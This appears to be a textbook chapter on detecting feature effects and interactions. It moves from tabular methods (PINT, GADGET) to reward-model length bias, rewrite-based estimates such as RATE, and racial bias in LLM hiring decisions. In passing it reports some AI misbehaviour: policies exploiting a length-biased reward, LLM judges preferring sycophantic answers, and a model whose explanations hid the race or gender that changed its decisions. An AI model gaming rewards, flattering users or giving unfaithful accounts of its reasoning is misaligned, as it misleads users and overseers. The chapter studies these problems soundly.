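The lineup's artificial data keep the main effects, whereas PINT's shuffling removes all effects. Data without interactions could have many different main effects, and PINT checks only the case with none, so Herbinger and colleagues call it a detection procedure rather than a formal statistical test. They prove that the false alarm rate stays within the chosen 5% if training is no more likely to find a false interaction in the real data than in the shuffled data. They expect this condition to hold in most cases, because a model that can learn real effects usually picks up fewer false ones.

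In their main simulation, the outcome was $\beta X_1X_2$ plus noise, and two other features had no effect. They trained support vector machines, which can learn smooth curves and interactions, on 500 rows and repeated each setting 1,000 times. With $\beta=0$, PINT selected each feature in about 5% of the runs, as intended. As $\beta$ increased to 3, it detected $X_1$ and $X_2$ in nearly every run, and false alarms for the other two features fell to zero.

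PINT also did well in the simulation with the near copy. It rejected $X_3$ and $X_4$ in all 30 runs and selected $X_1$ and $X_2$ with a few exceptions, all when it used ALE instead of ICE curves. When GADGET split only on the features PINT had selected, it tended to need fewer regions and removed about as much disagreement.

Strong correlation can still cause false alarms. In one test, the outcome depended on $X_1\cdot e^{X_2}$, and $X_3$ was almost equal to $e^{X_2}$. A model can learn the simpler product $X_1X_3$ instead, and PINT selected $X_3$ in more than 5% of the runs. The false alarm rate was also too high in another simulation with curved effects and a correlation of about 0.9, particularly with ICE curves. Herbinger and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation. These are errors about how the data were generated, since a model that has learned $X_1X_3$ does use that interaction.

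The procedure can reduce the number of plots to examine. For a random forest that classifies 4,601 emails as spam or not, Herbinger and colleagues first removed the 27 of 57 features with the least disagreement. PINT then selected 12 of the remaining 30.

They also applied PINT to a model trained to reproduce risk ratings from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. PINT selected all five features, including ethnicity and gender. On average, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American than for white defendants. GADGET then split the 3,373 defendants by age and number of earlier crimes, and the difference was especially large among older defendants with many earlier crimes and younger defendants with few.

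A feature that PINT leaves out may still be useful. In the bike rental model, PINT selected only the hour and whether it was a working day. When Herbinger and colleagues let GADGET split on temperature as well, the disagreement for the hour fell by another 15%.

### Costs and correlated features

The following table compares the computation needed for one feature in a dataset of 1,000 rows, with 50 grid values for the ICE curves. The first two methods also need the model's outputs for the original rows, which are computed once and reused for every feature.

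| Method | Work | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct change test | 1,000 runs per set of new values | Misses effects at values it doesn't try |
| Total effect share | 1,000 runs per set of new values | Very small for rare effects |
| Total H-statistic | 1,000,000 runs | No clear threshold |
| ICE scores | 50,000 runs | The spread alone can miss an interaction |
| Lineup | 19 retrained models and their ICE plots | Depends on the viewer and the additive model |
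| PINT | 100 or more retrained models, shared by all features | False alarms with strong correlation |

The H-statistic takes a lot of computation because it combines the feature value from every row with the other features from every row. Programs usually reduce the computation by sampling rows or using a coarse grid. The lineup and PINT require the training data and the ability to retrain the model, so an outside auditor who can only submit inputs and read the outputs can't use them.

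Correlated features are a problem for all these methods, as they are for partial dependence. For the model that adds risk only for pregnant men, the direct test detects a change and the total share is above zero. Both results are misleading if we care only about realistic inputs.

In that case, we can average the absolute values of the small local changes from an ALE plot within each interval. Opposite effects then can't cancel, and the inputs stay close to real ones. PINT can also use ALE, but Herbinger and colleagues found that it then detected weak interactions less reliably and that its results depended more on the choice of intervals.

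Drawing each new value from those that occur together with the row's other features respects the correlation, but the variance shares then no longer show which features the model uses. Suppose the model is $f=x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. The total share of $x_1$ falls to 19%, although the model uses nothing else. If the main share is also calculated from the binned average instead of the partial dependence curve, the main share of $x_2$ is 81%, although the model ignores it. If one column holds weight in kilograms and another holds weight in pounds, the total share is zero even for the column that the model uses, because the other column determines its value.

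## Language models and reward models

The methods so far all overwrite one column of a table, but text has no column for its length or tone, and a résumé can imply an applicant's race without stating it. We can count the words in an answer, but we can't set the count to 300 and leave everything else unchanged, because any words we add have their own meaning.

One way around this is to group existing texts by the property and average the model's output in each group, which gives a binned average plot. The other is to rewrite each text so that, ideally, only the property changes. Comparing a text with its rewrite is like comparing two points on one ICE curve. Averaging over many texts is then like computing partial dependence, usually at only two grid values.

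We can lengthen an answer by repeating its points, adding examples or using longer phrases, and a model may respond differently to each. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls it intractable to generate ideal versions of a text that differ in one attribute, and uses rewrites by a language model as approximations. This weakens the proof that a sloped partial dependence plot means the model uses the feature. If the output changes after a rewrite, the model responds to something in the rewrite, but it may not be the property we meant to change.

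### Length and reward in existing answers

Researchers have studied length most closely in reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. They then train a language model to write answers that get high scores. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores regardless of their content, the language model learns to write longer answers.

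In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) plotted the length of each answer against its reward in three datasets. The correlation was 0.72 for general questions (WebGPT), 0.55 for technical questions (Stack) and 0.67 for conversations (RLCD). They also grouped the answers by length into intervals of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared the average reward in each interval before and after reinforcement learning.

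On WebGPT, the training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens and raised the average reward by 0.82. Among answers of similar length, the reward rose by only 0.02, about 2% of the total gain. This share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When Singhal and colleagues used a stronger penalty to keep the trained model close to the original, the share on WebGPT was still only 15%.

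These comparisons show that much of the gain in reward came with a shift to longer answers. They can't show whether the reward model responds to length itself, because the average reward in each length bin also reflects whatever else longer answers have more of, such as relevant facts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that some of the correlation between length and reward reflects real informativeness, and cites a finding that the reward rises little beyond roughly 100 tokens. A reward model without a length bias can therefore still show a correlation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured a rank correlation of 0.37 in a model that its developers had trained to have no such bias.

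Two experiments in Singhal and colleagues' study provide evidence beyond the plots. In one, they balanced the WebGPT training data so that people had preferred the longer answer no more often than the shorter one. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting human preferences also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Apparently, little of what the reward model had learned from this dataset was unrelated to length.

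In the other experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after normal training. But the judges may favor long answers. And length can't be the whole explanation, because when they picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, the answers were even longer and won only 48% of the time.

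### Rewriting an answer twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) rewrites answers to estimate how a property such as length affects their reward. It treats each property as having two values, such as longer and shorter, and compares three estimates. For length, the naive estimate is the average reward of the long answers minus that of the short ones. The single-rewrite estimate compares the reward of each answer with that of a rewrite by GPT-4o, which is told to lengthen the short answers, shorten the long ones and change nothing else.

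GPT-4o's rewrites also remove stray formatting codes, correct punctuation and make the tone slightly more formal. If the reward model gives tidy text higher scores, a longer rewrite may score higher partly because it is tidier.

RATE therefore rewrites the rewrite back to the original length and leaves the original out of the comparison. For a short answer $y$, the two estimates are

$$\text{single}=R(y_{\text{long}})-R(y),\qquad \text{double}=R(y_{\text{long}})-R(y_{\text{long}\to\text{short}}),$$

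where $R$ is the reward. Both texts in the double-rewrite estimate have GPT-4o's style, so the effect of the style should cancel. For a long answer, the program shortens it first and then lengthens it again.

In one example, the question is why it feels good to shake our limbs after stretching. The original short answer has a reward of 0.113, the longer rewrite 0.127 and the shortened version of that rewrite 0.138. The single rewrite, which compares the original with the longer version, suggests that length adds 0.013 to the reward, while the double rewrite, which compares the two tidy versions, suggests that it subtracts 0.011.

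The article prints the rewards for eight other randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset in which people explain things in simple terms. We can use them to calculate all three estimates:

| Estimate | What we compare | Average effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Long and short originals | 0.014 |
| Single rewrite | Originals and rewrites | 0.019 |
| Double rewrite | Rewrites and rewrites of rewrites | 0.002 |

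The reward model ArmoRM gives the longer version the higher reward in all eight pairs with single rewrites, and in five with double rewrites. Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect of length on ArmoRM, but they show how much the result depends on the rewriting method.

Reber and colleagues applied both methods to full datasets and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a reward model with a reputation for length bias. The naive estimate was also much larger than RATE's here, and they conclude that earlier work may have overstated the bias. Another team had revised the model to remove the bias. RATE's estimates indicate that the revision succeeded but also lowered the reward for complex language, which a test of length alone would have missed.

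To check RATE against a known answer, Reber and colleagues used an accurate classifier that scores how positive a film review is, and assumed that length has almost no effect on its output. They selected about 9,000 reviews in different ways, from samples where length was unrelated to sentiment to one where every positive review was long and every negative one short. As length and sentiment became more correlated, the naive estimate of length's effect became large, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

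The side effects cancel on average only if both rewrites introduce the same kinds of side effects and these add the same amount to the reward whether the answer is long or short. If a formal tone raises the reward of long answers more than that of short ones, some of its effect remains in the estimate. RATE assumes that side effects don't interact with the property under study, although other aspects of the text, such as its topic, can interact with it.

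The first assumption can fail when a rewrite loses information. In one example, GPT-4o was asked to make a summary of treatment options for anxiety less helpful, and reduced it to "There are pills and talking." When asked to make this more helpful, it produced a request for more details. The rewards were 0.164 for the original, 0.047 for the first rewrite and 0.040 for the second. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness is therefore large, while the double-rewrite estimate is slightly negative because GPT-4o could not restore what it had removed. Reber and colleagues advise reading samples of the rewrites and adjusting the instructions until they work. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews costs only about 60 dollars.

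RATE also averages signed differences, so opposite effects can cancel. *DynaCF* (2026) avoids this by recording the absolute change in the reward gap between two answers when the better one is rewritten to neutralize surface properties such as formatting, verbosity or tone. It also records whether the worse answer now scores higher. This is the direct change test for text. But the side effects of rewriting can't cancel either, so we would need to compare the result with rewrites that leave the property alone. DynaCF also assigns a sensitivity of zero when it has no valid rewrite, so a zero may mean that the pair wasn't tested.

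### Lists, jargon and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's rewriting procedure in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to test five properties: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each property, they created pairs of answers to 100 questions, with one answer in each pair having more of the property than the other. They tested four reward models and three language models that act as judges, and asked three people to compare the answers in each pair.

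The models favored the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. The preference for lists isn't necessarily a fault, since people also liked them, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed with it in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

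Opposite effects can cancel in these percentages too, so a result of 50% doesn't prove that a property has no effect. The sample is also small, and with 100 questions for a single model, a result of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%.

The rewrites don't isolate the properties perfectly. In the article's example of added length, a sentence on the benefits of exercise is expanded to recommend jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and to mention the hormone cortisol. A model that scores the longer version higher might be responding to the new facts or the technical terms rather than the added length.

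Another approach is to vary the length requested in the prompt. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has models answer the same questions under several verbosity settings, then fits a line to average score against average length. The slope, averaged over two models, determines how much the benchmark lowers the scores of long answers and raises those of short ones. Using one correction for every answer assumes that length affects them all equally. The slope also includes the value of any extra medical content in the longer answers.

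### Hiring decisions

Changing an applicant's implied race is easier than changing length, because the tester can replace the name and leave the rest of the résumé unchanged. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with 111 real résumés for information technology jobs. They asked language models whether to interview each candidate, once with a name typical of Black Americans and once with a name typical of white Americans. They measured bias as the difference between the two acceptance rates. They also varied gender and found similar but generally smaller effects.

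Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results average over the four. With simple prompts, the four open-weight (downloadable) models that Karvonen and Marks tested had gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. They then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were leading commercial models at the time, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black over white candidates and women over men.

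When the three commercial models had to give a short explanation before deciding, they showed no measurable gap, even with the details about Meta. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

This is an interaction between implied race and context. Write $f$ for the model's decision (1 for yes and 0 for no), $r$ for the rest of the résumé and $c$ for the context. The gap in a given context is

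$$G(c)=E_r\big[f(\text{Black name},r,c)-f(\text{white name},r,c)\big].$$

A test with simple prompts measures $G$ at only one value of $c$. Adding more résumés makes this estimate more precise but doesn't measure $G$ at other values. The test therefore misses a gap that appears only in other contexts, even if the gap wouldn't cancel out in an average over those contexts.

Part of the change may come from the acceptance rates. With simple prompts, the open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, which leaves little room for a name to raise the rate. With realistic prompts, they accepted 40% to 83%. Mistral's rate fell from 87% to 40%. An 11-point gap around 40% corresponds to a difference of about 0.46 in log-odds, which would produce a gap of about 5 points around 87%, but the observed gap there was only 2 points. This rough calculation, which treats all résumés as equally strong,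 suggests that high acceptance rates explain some of the change but not all of it.

Very low acceptance rates cause the same problem. A model that rejects every candidate has a gap of zero, even if it would show a gap under a less demanding instruction. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone when told to accept only the top 10%, so Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test.

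The gap doesn't show how many decisions changed, either. With 111 résumés, a gap of 10.8 points could mean that 12 candidates get an interview only with the Black name, or that 32 do and another 20 get one only with the white name. We can tell these cases apart by counting the two kinds of change separately.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's implied race or gender, in a scenario where the model had a gap of 10 to 11 points. None of the model's reasoning mentioned race or gender.

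Removing names from applications doesn't necessarily remove the effect. In another test, Karvonen and Marks left out the names and added a line about membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). When given the details about Meta, the open-weight models favored candidates from the historically Black institutions.

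A college can imply other things besides race, such as prestige, so this comparison is less clear than the one with names. Karvonen and Marks had already used a separate set of artificial examples to find patterns in the models' internal activity that distinguish Black from white candidates. When they neutralized these patterns to test whether race was responsible, the gap between colleges shrank considerably. This supports race as an explanation, though prestige may also have contributed.

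### Random answers and the choice of prompts

A language model usually chooses its words at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can get a yes in one run and a no in the next. Suppose a model accepts each of 111 candidates with a probability of one half, whatever the name. The measured gap then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{111}}\approx 0.067,$$

or 6.7 points, and about 55 decisions will differ between the two names by pure chance. With 20 runs per résumé and name, the standard deviation falls to 1.5 points. If the model answers only yes or no, the tester can avoid this noise by recording the probability of a yes instead of sampling an answer. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that probability depends on the reasoning, so the tester still needs several runs.

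A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. The randomness in those experiments comes from the language model that writes or rewrites the answers. If we rewrite the same answers again, we get somewhat different texts and a somewhat different estimate.

The error bars in the hiring study cover only some of the uncertainty. Karvonen and Marks calculate the standard error of the average over the four instructions as if the errors of the four runs were independent. If the runs are equally precise, this gives half the standard error of a single run. But all four runs use the same résumés, so their errors are probably correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, the bars should be twice as wide. The bars also don't show how much the gap depends on the instruction. The gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction.

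The prompts serve the same role as the rows of a dataset in partial dependence, so the average depends on which prompts the tester includes. If half of the prompts were simple and half contained the details about Meta, Mistral's average gap would be about 6.5 points, which describes neither half. Reporting the gap separately for each context is more informative. A company checking its own hiring tool should use the prompts it actually sends.

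Karvonen and Marks found biases in the same direction when they used details about General Motors and Palantir, so the result isn't specific to Meta. However, their prompts generally lacked the detailed job descriptions that employers use, and adding those could change the gap again. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only single questions in English, and they note that sycophancy in particular may work differently over a longer conversation.
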